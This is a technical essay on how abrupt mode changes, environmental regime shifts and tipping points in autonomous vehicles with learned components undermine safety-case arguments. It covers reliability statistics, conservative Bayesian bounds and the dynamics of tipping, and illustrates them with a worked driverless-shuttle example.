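# Mode transitions and tipping points in learned autonomous systems, and what they do to safety cases

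## Safety cases, modes and tipping points: the basic ideas

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Engineers have long written them for reactors, railways and weapons, and now write them for driverless vehicles. Many of the newer systems contain parts that developers train on data instead of programming with explicit rules. Such a system can change its behaviour abruptly, as when a steering controller that ran smoothly starts to swing from side to side. Its surroundings can also change abruptly, as when a wet road freezes. The evidence in the safety case may then no longer describe the system or its environment.

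Safety cases developed in response to industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Standards in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control now require them, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). Safety cases were adopted later for road vehicles. They have become best practice for autonomous vehicles since UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, appeared in 2020, according to Wagner and Carlan's *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (2024).

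In January 2026 a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted a draft global regulation that requires manufacturers to submit a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the rules in June, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft set no numerical performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which makes the quality of each manufacturer's argument very important. Another regulation, on approving vehicles with automated driving systems under a 1958 treaty, is still pending. A United Nations notice of 30 July (2026) gives the treaty's parties six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth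 of them do.

### The parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence's glossary entry *Safety Case* ties safety to "a given application in a given operating environment". A small invented example shows why both the application and the environment matter.

Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle between its railway station and its hospital. The shuttle travels at 25 km/h, and its cameras detect a person on the road from 20 metres away. The operator claims that the shuttle can stop before it reaches anyone who steps out at that distance. The evidence comes from braking tests on a dry track, where the shuttle stopped from full speed in about 7 metres. The argument is that 7 metres is less than 20 and the route resembles the track, so the shuttle will also stop in time on the route. The resemblance is an assumption that nobody tested.

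Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the British defence research laboratory Dstl, define these parts in much the same way. A claim states some property of the system, evidence is the factual basis for the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. A claim made without justification is an assumption. They point out that a top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to support or refute directly. Engineers therefore break it into smaller claims (the cameras detect people at 20 metres, the brakes respond within half a second) until evidence can settle each one.

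The shuttle's stopping distance follows from school physics. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes bite, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* the friction coefficient, a number for how well the tyres grip, then

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² / (2*μg*).

With a delay of half a second and a coefficient of 0.7, typical of dry asphalt, the formula gives 7.0 metres. On wet asphalt, at 0.5, it gives 8.4 metres. On ice, at 0.1, it gives 28 metres, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian. So the claim can hold on a wet road as well as a dry one, provided that the coefficient is above about 0.15 and that the brakes work on a slippery surface as they did on the track. No test had checked the second condition.

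Wagner and Carlan call such an argument valid if its premises, when assumed true, give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are in fact true. The shuttle's argument becomes unsound on the first icy morning, even though its text has not changed.

### Learned components

A learned component is a part whose behaviour developers fitted to data or to a reward instead of writing it as explicit rules. The shuttle has both learned and rule-based parts. Its braking logic is a rule that applies the brakes fully if a person is in the path within 20 metres. An engineer can read that rule and predict the command for every input.

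Developers built the pedestrian detector differently. They collected street images, had people mark the pedestrians in them, and ran a program that adjusted the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs matched the marks. Paterson and colleagues describe this training formally. An unknown function *f* gives the right label for every image. Developers have only a finite list of examples, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), and they look for a function *h* that approximates *f* by searching for one that reduces a measure of error, the loss. The examples cover a tiny part of what a camera can record, since a single high-definition frame contains over six million values. Developers have to find out how *h* behaves on the rest.

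Other components are trained by reinforcement learning. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, describes this as an agent taking actions in an environment, where each action in a given state yields a reward. The shuttle's steering controller learned this way in a simulator, where it received rewards for staying near the centre of the lane.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey from the University of York, report that writing a full specification and checking the network against it is impractical for perception, because nobody can completely specify a concept such as "pedestrian". It is unclear, for example, whether the term covers a child in a pushchair or a cyclist walking beside the bicycle. Labelled examples have to stand in for the definition, and people label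 inconsistently. In one experiment that the survey cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Street images may be easier to label than web pages, but the same kind of problem arises. Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour partial specifications, which state the key requirements and leave the rest to checks during operation.

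*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) relays a broader complaint from the safety engineer Philip Koopman that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. The V-model is the usual scheme in which engineers refine requirements level by level and then check each level's result. A trained network whose internal numbers are fixed normally returns the same output for the same image, so the uncertainty is about how it will perform on images it hasn't been tested on. Testers know how often the network was right on the images they tried and must infer how often it will be right on all the others. That inference is reasonable as long as the new images resemble the tested ones.

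### The operational design domain

For an automated vehicle, the "given environment" of the safety case is called the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is meant, and argued, to operate safely. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a working paper on the UN rules, defines it similarly. The draft global regulation is more concrete. According to Sidley's summary, manufacturers must describe the geographic limits; the type, condition and speed limits of the roads; the weather and lighting; and the other road users and traffic.

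The shuttle's ODD might cover the three-kilometre route from station to hospital, at up to 25 km/h, by day or under street lighting, in dry weather or rain, among ordinary town traffic, and exclude snow and ice. The operator then claims nothing about ice. More generally, Paterson and colleagues point out that the arguments in a safety case hold only while their stated context holds. The exclusion protects people only if a sensor on the shuttle or a person at the depot detects the ice and triggers a response. Regulators also set rules for what a vehicle must do at the boundary of its ODD.

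Even simple requirements depend on the ODD. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that combine physical parts with learned software, gives the example "maintain a safe distance", which becomes precise only when someone specifies the context, the operating modes and the assumptions about the environment. For the shuttle, a safe distance is 7 metres on a dry road and 28 metres on ice.

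An ODD lists conditions that people can name, but a learned component may have weak spots that the list doesn't single out. The shuttle's detector might miss people when low sun reflects off wet asphalt, even though the ODD includes both daylight and rain.

### Four kinds of change

A mode is a qualitatively distinct pattern of system behaviour, whether or not anybody designed it. A regime is a qualitatively distinct state of the environment. For a city's vehicles, normal traffic is one regime and a city-wide blackout is another.

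Some mode changes are part of the design. When one of the shuttle's cameras fails, the software sounds a chime and hands the controls to an attendant on board. Engineers chose the trigger and wrote down what should happen before and after it, so they can rehearse the handover and include a claim about it in the safety case. Everyone involved knows that the handover exists, though it can still go badly if the attendant is looking at a phone.

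The shuttle can also enter a mode that nobody designed. In the simulator, the steering motor responded to each command within a tenth of a second. On the street, the motor ages and responds more slowly. For a while the shuttle drives as before. Then one day its steering corrections arrive so late that they overshoot, first one way and then the other, and the shuttle weaves along its lane. The software still reports that it is driving normally. The shuttle has entered a new mode without a command, and its safety case contains no claim about weaving because its writers did not know the mode existed.

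A regime change happens outside the vehicle. Rain falls in the evening, the temperature drops, and the wet road turns to ice. The shuttle has not changed and still behaves as its designers intended, but its stopping distance has more than tripled. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) restates an old scheme from requirements engineering that fits this case: *D*, *S* ⊨ *R*. If the domain assumptions *D* about the world hold, a machine that meets its specification *S* will satisfy the requirement *R*. For the shuttle, *D* includes sufficient grip, *S* is full braking within half a second of detecting a person, and *R* is that the person comes to no harm. On ice the shuttle still meets *S*, so an engineer who inspected only the shuttle would find no fault, but *R* fails because *D* is false.

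Drift is slower. Over a year, the tyres wear and traffic polishes the road, so the friction coefficient falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and the dry stopping distance grows from 7.0 to 7.6 metres. Behaviour and environment have both changed slightly, but not in kind. The old test results are slightly out of date, and a yearly retest would correct that. Drift has reduced the margin, which is the distance between the present operating condition and the nearest known threshold, but a coefficient of 0.60 is still far from 0.15.

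These changes can trigger one another, which is one reason people confuse them. A cold night that ices the road may also thicken the grease in the steering motor and start the weave, causing a regime change outside and a mode change inside within the same hour. Drift can also end in a sudden change if it reaches a threshold, as with the ageing motor. An investigator who saw only the weave might look for a sudden cause and find none.

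### Tipping points and hysteresis

A tipping point is a threshold past which a small change has a large effect that does not simply reverse when the change is undone. Suppose the shuttle's weave begins when the steering delay reaches 0.30 seconds. At 0.29 the shuttle holds its lane, and at 0.31 it swings half a metre to either side. If a mechanic then brings the delay back to 0.29, the weaving continues, and it stops only when the delay falls below 0.20.

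This can happen because wide swings call for faster steering than the motor can deliver. During a weave, the motor therefore falls further behind its commands than it would in calm driving, and the extra delay keeps the swings going. Hysteresis is the general name for this dependence of a system's present state on its history, in which removing the cause does not immediately remove the effect.

At delays between 0.20 and 0.30 seconds, the shuttle therefore has two possible modes, and its history determines which one it is in. A track test at 0.25 seconds that starts from smooth driving will end in a pass, but the same shuttle with the same delay may weave in service after a pothole knocks it hard enough. The test result is a poor guide to how the shuttle will behave on the street, even though the tester made no mistake.

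Many thresholds have no hysteresis. The stopping claim, for example, fails when the friction coefficient drops below 0.15 and holds again as soon as the coefficient rises back above it, whatever happened in between. Such a threshold is dangerous, but it is easier to manage because restoring the old conditions restores safety. Mathematicians distinguish several ways a system can tip, and some give more warning than others.

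The steering motor would cause similar trouble for a hand-written controller, but the engineer would have the steering equations and could often calculate the 0.30 threshold from them. A learned controller's threshold depends on numbers produced by training, and finding it usually takes a deliberate search.

### Before deployment, or in time

Anyone who has to approve the shuttle needs to know whether a transition can be foreseen, or at least bounded, before the shuttle carries passengers. If it cannot, they need to know whether someone or something can catch it in time.

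The ice is easy to foresee because it is a familiar hazard and a formula gives the threshold. The operator can write it into the ODD. The weave is harder to foresee because the engineers would have to suspect that steering delay matters, then test the shuttle at delays it does not yet have, from both rough and smooth starts. Tests will not reveal a threshold in a quantity that nobody thought to vary.

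Catching a transition means measuring something during operation. Wagner and Carlan distinguish evidence, which supports a claim and which developers mostly collect beforehand, from safety performance indicators, which are measurements that reveal when a claim might be false. For the shuttle, wheel slip would be a natural measurement. If the sensors detect ice while the road ahead is clear, slowing from 25 to 20 km/h is enough, because the stopping distance on ice falls to about 18.5 metres, less than the 20 metres at which the cameras detect a person. If the first sign of ice is a skid when someone is already in the road, the measurement comes too late to help.

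## Which steps of a safety argument a transition breaks

The shuttle's safety case included an untested inference from a dry track to the real route. Most safety cases include several such steps, and each relies on something staying the same.

| Step in the argument | What has to stay the same | A change that breaks the step |
|---|---|---|
| From tests to operation | The mix of conditions | Storms become more common |
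| From past to future operation | The system and its surroundings | A worn motor crosses a threshold |
| From simulation to reality | Everything that matters and that the simulator leaves out | The real motor responds more slowly than the simulated one |
| From safe parts to a safe whole | The way the parts affect one another | A slower motor makes a sound controller overshoot |
| From two protections to a tiny joint failure rate | The independence of their failures | Fog blinds the camera and the laser scanner together |

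### From tests to operation

Software engineers have a standard way to connect test results to real use, which Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies to chatbots and similar services. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that demand *x* comes up in use, and let *O*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. Then

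probability of failure on a demand = Σ *O*(*x*) *P*(*x*).

*O* depends on the system, while *P*, the operational profile, depends on its surroundings. The probability of failure can therefore rise when only *P* changes, without any new fault in the system. Two people using the same program can likewise face different failure rates because their operational profiles differ.

Safety-critical systems often finish their tests without a failure, and engineers must then estimate how high the failure rate could still be. If the true rate is *λ* per hour, the chance of *n* hours without a failure is *e*^(−*λn*). That chance falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. Drug researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, and the medical literature has discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring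 the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For *n* separate trials, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), by the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*.

Suppose a fleet of shuttles has run for a million hours without a failure, 999,000 of them in normal weather and 1,000 in storms. The rule gives about 3 failures per million hours for normal weather and 3 per thousand hours for storms. To get a bound for operation as a whole, weight each figure by its share of the time:

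- storms 0.1% of the time: 0.999 × 3/999,000 + 0.001 × 3/1,000 ≈ 6 per million hours
- storms 10% of the time: 0.9 × 3/999,000 + 0.1 × 3/1,000 ≈ 3 per ten thousand hours

The second bound is about fifty times worse than the first, although the shuttles are the same. They may handle storms well, but 1,000 hours are too few to show it.

Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so their sum has a confidence level of only about 90%. Raising each bound to 97.5% confidence restores 95% for the sum. It also replaces the 3 in the rule with 3.7, which gives an overall bound of 7.4 per million hours when storms take up 0.1% of the time and 3.7 per ten thousand when they take up 10%. Using the whole record at once avoids adding two bounds. It implies with 95% confidence that 999,000 *λ*₁ + 1,000 *λ*₂ is at most 3, where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the rates in normal weather and in storms.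 The highest overall rate this allows is 3 per million hours in the first case and 3 per ten thousand in the second, so the bound grows a hundredfold, as does the share of time spent in storms. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, treat this problem for protection systems whose test profile differs from their profile in service.

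Even the 1,000 storm hours may provide less evidence than 1,000 independent tests. If they came from 40 storms of 25 hours each, and failure depends mostly on the kind of storm, they effectively amount to 40 tests. The bound is then 3/40, or 7.5% per storm. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) proposes including doubt about independence in the assessment.

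If the fleet has never encountered a regime, *n* = 0 and the rule gives no bound. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate within each regime is fixed, but a mode transition can change it. Once a shuttle has begun to weave, its 999,000 calm hours come from a different pattern of driving, even if the weather is fine.

### From past operation to future operation

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508, an international standard on the safety of electronic and software systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They suggest that this may be too strict, since experience with a slightly different system or setting is still relevant, though less so. They accept that a small change can radically reduce reliability but consider this rare. They may be right about most changes,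 but near a tipping point a small change can cause a large loss of reliability, so an assessor would want to know how close the system is to one before relying on their judgement.

The simplest way to reuse old data is to pool them with the new, but pooling can hide a transition for a long time. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) explains that the more data engineers have on the old system, the more slowly the estimate moves to the new failure rate. Suppose the fleet's failure rate jumps to 1 per thousand hours after its million hours without a failure. A thousand hours later there has been perhaps one failure, and the pooled estimate is still about 1 per million. After a further million hours and a thousand failures, the estimate is still only half the true rate.

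Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful approach. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a complete statement of how probable the assessor finds each possible failure rate, and updates it with the evidence. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. In the conservative version, they state one or two beliefs they can defend, and the method computes the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs gives.

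In the founding example, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that a system fails on fewer than a fraction *y* of demands. At worst, the fraction is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

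(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

The doubt *x* usually has the largest effect on the result. To use 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, an expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the true figure is no worse than 1 in 10,000. Strigini (2025) gave a milder example at a workshop, where 90% confidence in 10⁻⁷ and a 10% chance that the true figure is 10⁻² combine to about 10⁻³. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) argues that such doubt is reasonable even after thorough checks, using the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

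Failure-free operation reduces the doubt quickly. An expert who is 99% sure that the probability of failure on demand is at most 0.0005 can at first claim only 0.0105, but can claim 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands. Those demands have to be representative of real use, and the testers have to recognise every failure. If a transition makes the demands unrepresentative, the expert can again claim only 0.0105, or a higher probability if the original 99% confidence also depended on the old conditions.

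A related method concerns the length of future operation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, start from a probability *F* that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. After *T* demands without a mishap, the probability of getting through the next *kT* demands is at least the smallest value, over all failure probabilities *q*, of

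[*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *q*)^((*k*+1)*T*)] / [*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *q*)^*T*].

With *F* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the formula gives 0.94, so one year without a mishap for a fleet of constant size supports 94% confidence in five more. The formula assumes that mishaps on different demands are independent and that their probability does not change over time. Bishop and his co-authors warn against using summer operation to predict winter. If the summer record does not count, *T* is zero and the guarantee falls back to *F*, or 90%. They also think a substantial *F* is plausible only for simple systems in controlled places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, and not for the learned driving functions of a car on public roads.

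*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the conservative method to a car that moves from city A to city B. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the car has no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers in the United States (*p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸), and starts out 90% sure that its rate is a hundred times lower (*ε* = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰). In city A alone, reaching that confidence takes 69 million miles without a fatality. Classical statistics, which ignores the prior belief, would require 275 million.

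For city B the assessor adds a confidence *φ* that B is no more dangerous for the car than A. Write *θ* for the initial 90%, and *n*_A and *n*_B for the fatality-free miles in each city. Apart from a negligible correction, the guaranteed confidence about B is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*), where

- *a* = (*φ* + *θ* − 1)(1 − *ε*)^(*n*_A + *n*_B)
- *b* = (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^(*n*_A + *n*_B)
- *c* = (1 − *φ*)(1 − *p*)^(*n*_B)

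The term *c* stands for the possibility that the car is excellent in A and unsafe in B. It does not contain *n*_A, so driving in A cannot shrink it. After 69 million miles in A, an assessor who is certain that the car is no less safe in B than in A (*φ* = 1) needs no further miles in B, one who is 99% sure needs 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million. The 170 million exceeds the 69 million for A because the assessor has no direct belief about how safe the car is in B, only the weaker belief that B is no worse than A. If *φ* is 10% or less, the guaranteed confidence is zero at any mileage.

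Even in the easy case, when conditions become milder, old operational evidence helps only modestly. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged vehicle that goes from winter to summer driving, with adverse scenarios falling from 14% to 9% of the total. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. A fleet that passes from normal weather into storms faces harsher conditions, so an honest assessor would set *φ* low, and the old record would give little or no support.

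These guarantees are easy to misuse. The worst-case prior differs from one claim to the next, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, so a figure that is pessimistic for the next demand can be optimistic when an engineer uses it to predict a whole year. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs which count failures without separating false alarms from missed hazards can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Similarly, the storm calculation requires a log that records the weather.

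### From simulation to reality

Developers simulate far more driving than they can do on roads. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously and simulated more than 10 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues. Simulated miles can reveal faults and reduce statistical uncertainty, but only about the simulated world. Simulating ten billion miles would not reveal the shuttle's weave, because its simulated motor never slows down.

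A simulator that is accurate when engineers validate it can become wrong later, because the real motor ages and the simulated one does not. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend that developers justify their confidence in both the modelled behaviour and the simulation software, as well as any changes engineers make to the system so that it runs in the simulator.

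Records from real roads can depend on simulation too. If a safety monitor brakes and nothing happens, analysts may want to know whether the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe reconstructing what would have happened without it, and note that the answer depends on the model used. If other drivers behave differently in a blackout, analysts using a model of ordinary traffic can mislabel a real event.

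### From safe parts to a safe whole

Safety cases usually split a system into parts and argue about each one. For example, the shuttle's steering motor might respond within the 0.35 seconds its supplier promised, while the learned controller passed all its tests with a motor that took 0.1 seconds. Both parts have good evidence behind them, but the shuttle still weaves when the motor slows with age. The failure arises in the loop between the parts, which neither set of tests covered.

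Proofs about single parts can mislead in the same way. A network is pointwise robust if small changes to one particular input, such as an image, do not change its output. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that this property does not support a claim that the whole vehicle is robust. They advise engineers to derive safety requirements from the service as a whole, including roadside sensors and remote systems, before assigning them to components. Vehicles that are each safe alone can also cause trouble together, as in the San Francisco blackout, which a later section discusses.

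A safety monitor is a simple checker that watches a complex driving system and brakes when that system breaks a rule. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini point out in their 2022 paper that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness without considering the vehicle it watches. A monitor that catches 99% of one vehicle's errors may catch far fewer of another's, because the errors are different. It can also catch fewer errors in the same vehicle if retraining changes the mistakes the driving network makes.

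### From two protections to a tiny joint failure rate

Multiplying two sensors' miss rates can greatly underestimate how often both miss when the same conditions degrade both. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in clear air and 90% in fog, which covers 0.1% of encounters. Each sensor then misses about 1 in 1,000 overall, and multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 1 in a million. But both actually miss in 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 of encounters, or about 1 in 1,200, which is roughly 800 times the multiplied figure, even though the sensors fail independently of each other in clear air and independently in fog. If the fog share rises to 10%, both miss about 1 pedestrian in 12.

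The probability that both protections fail is Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the share of regime *i*, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two protections' failure probabilities in that regime. Multiplying their average failure probabilities gives the right answer only if the regimes that are hard for one protection are no harder than usual for the other.

The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which had no learned parts, shows how much a safety case can depend on a second protection system. It has a software-based system and a simpler hardware one, either of which can protect the reactor. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount that in the early 1990s experts could not agree that the evidence for the software supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the hardware system. Extensive testing after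 the reactor was licensed supported the 1 in 1,000 figure. Using two different technologies makes a shared failure less likely, but relying on the second system makes any condition that disables both more serious. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues also recommend diverse protections for autonomous vehicles, and advise engineers to estimate the correlation between failures, from experiments where possible, rather than assume independence.

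### Which evidence survives

After a transition, the old test records are still accurate for the conditions they were collected in. The million-hour fleet still has good evidence about normal weather, but that evidence no longer supports a claim about operation as a whole.

A proof still applies after a transition if its premises are still true. If engineers have proved from the shuttle's code and processor timing that it commands full braking in time, that result still applies on ice, because ice affects neither the code nor the timing. A proof that the shuttle stops within 20 metres would need sufficient grip as a premise, so it would no longer apply on ice, even though it contains no error. Its advantage over a track test is that the premise is explicit, so engineers know what to measure.

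Physical limits hold through any change of mode or retraining, since no controller can stop a vehicle in a shorter distance than *v*²/(2*μg*). At 25 km/h on ice, this distance is about 25 metres, which is beyond the cameras' range. This evidence counts against safety, but it is reliable.

Some comparisons also survive a transition. Salako, Strigini and Zhao discuss a system that gains an extra, independent safety monitor. If the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed, it is no worse than the old one under any mix of demands. Both systems may still be poor in the new regime, though, and extra safety equipment has occasionally made things worse. Stress tests can carry over too. If they include a larger share of the hard types of demand than real use does, and the failure probability for each type stays the same, their results are pessimistic for real use. For some programs,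 assessors can even derive a maximum failure rate that holds under any change of profile, as Bishop (2002) showed in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and proposed reusable templates for safety cases, mainly for generative AI and software agents. They write that retraining, fine-tuning, refreshed data and new tools "invalidate static evidence", meaning evidence that developers collect once and don't update. They contrast such systems with aircraft software, which is frozen after certification, and conclude that developers must regenerate claims and evidence as the system changes.

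The claim is strongest for tests of a network's behaviour. Retraining changes the network's weights, so the old pass rate belongs to a different function and is no guide to the new one without an argument linking the two versions. The claim goes too far as a general rule, because physical limits and proofs about unmodified code survive an update. The two-city formula from Zhao, Salako and colleagues also covers a new version of the same car. It lets old miles keep part of their value, but how much depends heavily on how well anyone can show that the change was harmless.

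The contrast with frozen software also understates the problem, because a shuttle whose software is frozen still meets icy roads and its motor still ages. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety cases already deal with drift in operation, and that the context of use affects risk.

Their most troubling case is an application built on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. An operator who doesn't know about an update won't know to restart the count of failure-free hours or revise the safety case. New hours will be added to the old total, and the 3/*n* bound will keep improving even if the new model is worse.

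## Four ways a system can tip

An assessor who wants to reuse old evidence has to judge how close the system is to a tipping point and what could push it past that point. Climate scientists, ecologists and mathematicians developed most of the theory, and they apply it to open systems, whose inputs change over time. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three mechanisms. A slowly changing condition can cross a threshold, random disturbances can push the system out of its normal state, or conditions can change faster than the system can follow. *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks* (Halekotte and Feudel, 2020) describes a fourth, in which a single large shock tips the system. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) also lists phase-dependent tipping, in which the outcome depends on the timing of a disturbance.

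None of these studies dealt with learned systems. The mathematics still applies to any system whose present state affects how it changes next, including a vehicle with a learned controller, but engineers can rarely write down a learned controller's equation.

### A condition crosses a threshold

The standard example has one state *x* and one condition *r*:

d*x*/d*t* = *r* + *x* − *x*³.

The left side is the rate at which *x* changes, so *x* stays constant when the right side is zero. At *r* = 0, this happens when *x* is −1, 0 or 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, because *x* returns to them after a small push, while the state at 0 is unstable. *x* behaves much like a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them. Suppose the valley at 1 is the system's normal mode and the valley at −1 is a fault mode, such as weaving.

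Lowering *r* makes the normal valley shallower and brings the hilltop closer. In this table, the barrier is the height of the hilltop above the floor of the normal valley.

| *r* | Normal state *x* | Distance to hilltop | Recovery rate | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| −0.14 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.54 | 0.125 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.025 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.0003 |

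The recovery rate is how fast a small disturbance dies away. After one unit of time, 14% of the disturbance remains at *r* = 0, 42% at *r* = −0.30 and 83% at *r* = −0.38. This slower recovery is a possible warning signal, which a later section examines.

At *r* = −0.385 the normal valley and the hilltop merge and disappear, which mathematicians call a fold. The state then falls to about −1.15, the floor of the other valley. Raising *r* back to −0.37 restores the normal valley, but *x* stays in the fault mode because the fault valley disappears only when *r* rises above +0.385. An operator would have to raise *r* by 0.77 to undo a change of a few hundredths.

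### Noise pushes the system over the barrier

Small random disturbances can carry *x* over the hilltop while *r* stays constant. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the formula for the average wait before this happens:

average wait ≈ [2π / √(*ab*)] × exp(2*B*/*σ*²).

Here *B* is the barrier, *σ*² is the variance the noise adds per unit of time, *a* is the recovery rate in the valley, and *b* is the rate at which *x* moves away from the hilltop.

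The barrier matters so much because it is in the exponent. Suppose the noise makes 2*B*/*σ*² equal to 14 at *r* = 0. The average wait is then about 5.3 million units of time, or 62 days if a unit is one second. Halving the barrier lowers the exponent to 7 and shortens the wait by a factor of about 1,100, apart from a small change in the term in front of the exponential. Doubling the noise variance has the same effect.

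In the table, the barrier has halved at *r* = −0.14, little more than a third of the way to the threshold, and the average wait is about 1.6 hours. The recovery rate has fallen by less than a quarter, so an engineer watching only that rate would probably not be alarmed.

Berglund also reports that when the noise is weak, waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so a system that has run for 50 days is no closer to tipping than one that started today. This is the constant failure rate that the rule of three assumes, so failure-free hours count as evidence as long as the barrier and the noise stay the same. A 1,000-hour test at *r* = 0 has about an even chance of passing without a transition, and a pass would support a bound of 3 transitions per thousand hours. That bound would not hold at *r* = −0.14, where the true rate is more than 600 per thousand hours.

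The formula assumes weak Gaussian white noise, meaning many small, independent pushes. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) extends it to disturbances that are chaotic rather than random, if they vary much faster than the system. Neither version covers a vehicle that mostly meets small bumps and occasionally a deep pothole. An engineer who measured the noise on a smooth road would overestimate the time before the system tips.

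### Conditions change too fast

A system can also tip although every fixed value of the condition is safe. Ashwin and colleagues use the example

d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *L*)² − *m*,

where *m* is a positive constant and *L* is the condition that changes. For any fixed *L*, there is a valley at *x* = −*L* − √*m* and a hilltop at *x* = −*L* + √*m*. Changing *L* moves both by the same amount, so the distance between them is always 2√*m*. A test at any fixed value of *L* would find the same healthy system.

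Now let *L* rise steadily at speed *s*. The position relative to the moving landscape is *y* = *x* + *L*, and it follows

d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − *m* + *s*.

If *s* is less than *m*, *y* settles at −√(*m* − *s*), behind the valley floor. If *s* is greater than *m*, the right side is always positive, so *y* grows without limit and the system tips. With *m* = 1, the state trails the valley floor by 0.29 at a speed of 0.5 and by 0.68 at a speed of 0.9. At a speed of 1.1, it crosses the hilltop after about 8 units of time.

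A brief change can therefore be harmless even above the critical speed. At a speed of 1.1, *L* has to rise by almost 9 before the system tips. If *L* rises by less than 2√*m* in total, the system cannot tip at any speed, because its old position is still on the safe side of the new hilltop. *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2018) states this as a theorem for systems with one state variable, but the result can fail for systems with more than one.

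Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, recommend a similar check. If the old resting state would lie beyond the new hilltop, some change in conditions is fast enough to tip the system. They found such cases in models of a food chain, an Atlantic ocean current and a power grid. They suggest that a near-blackout in England after a football semi-final in 1990 was a real example. The grid operator had prepared for high demand, but not for extra time and penalties. When the match ended, demand rose too quickly for the controllers to react, although the peak was manageable.

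Ashwin and colleagues derive a general limit on how fast a system's resting state can move without causing the system to tip, assuming the system returns to that state at a steady rate. The system trails its resting state by a lag equal to the speed of that state divided by the recovery rate. It is safe while the lag stays below the tipping radius, the largest distance from which it can still recover.

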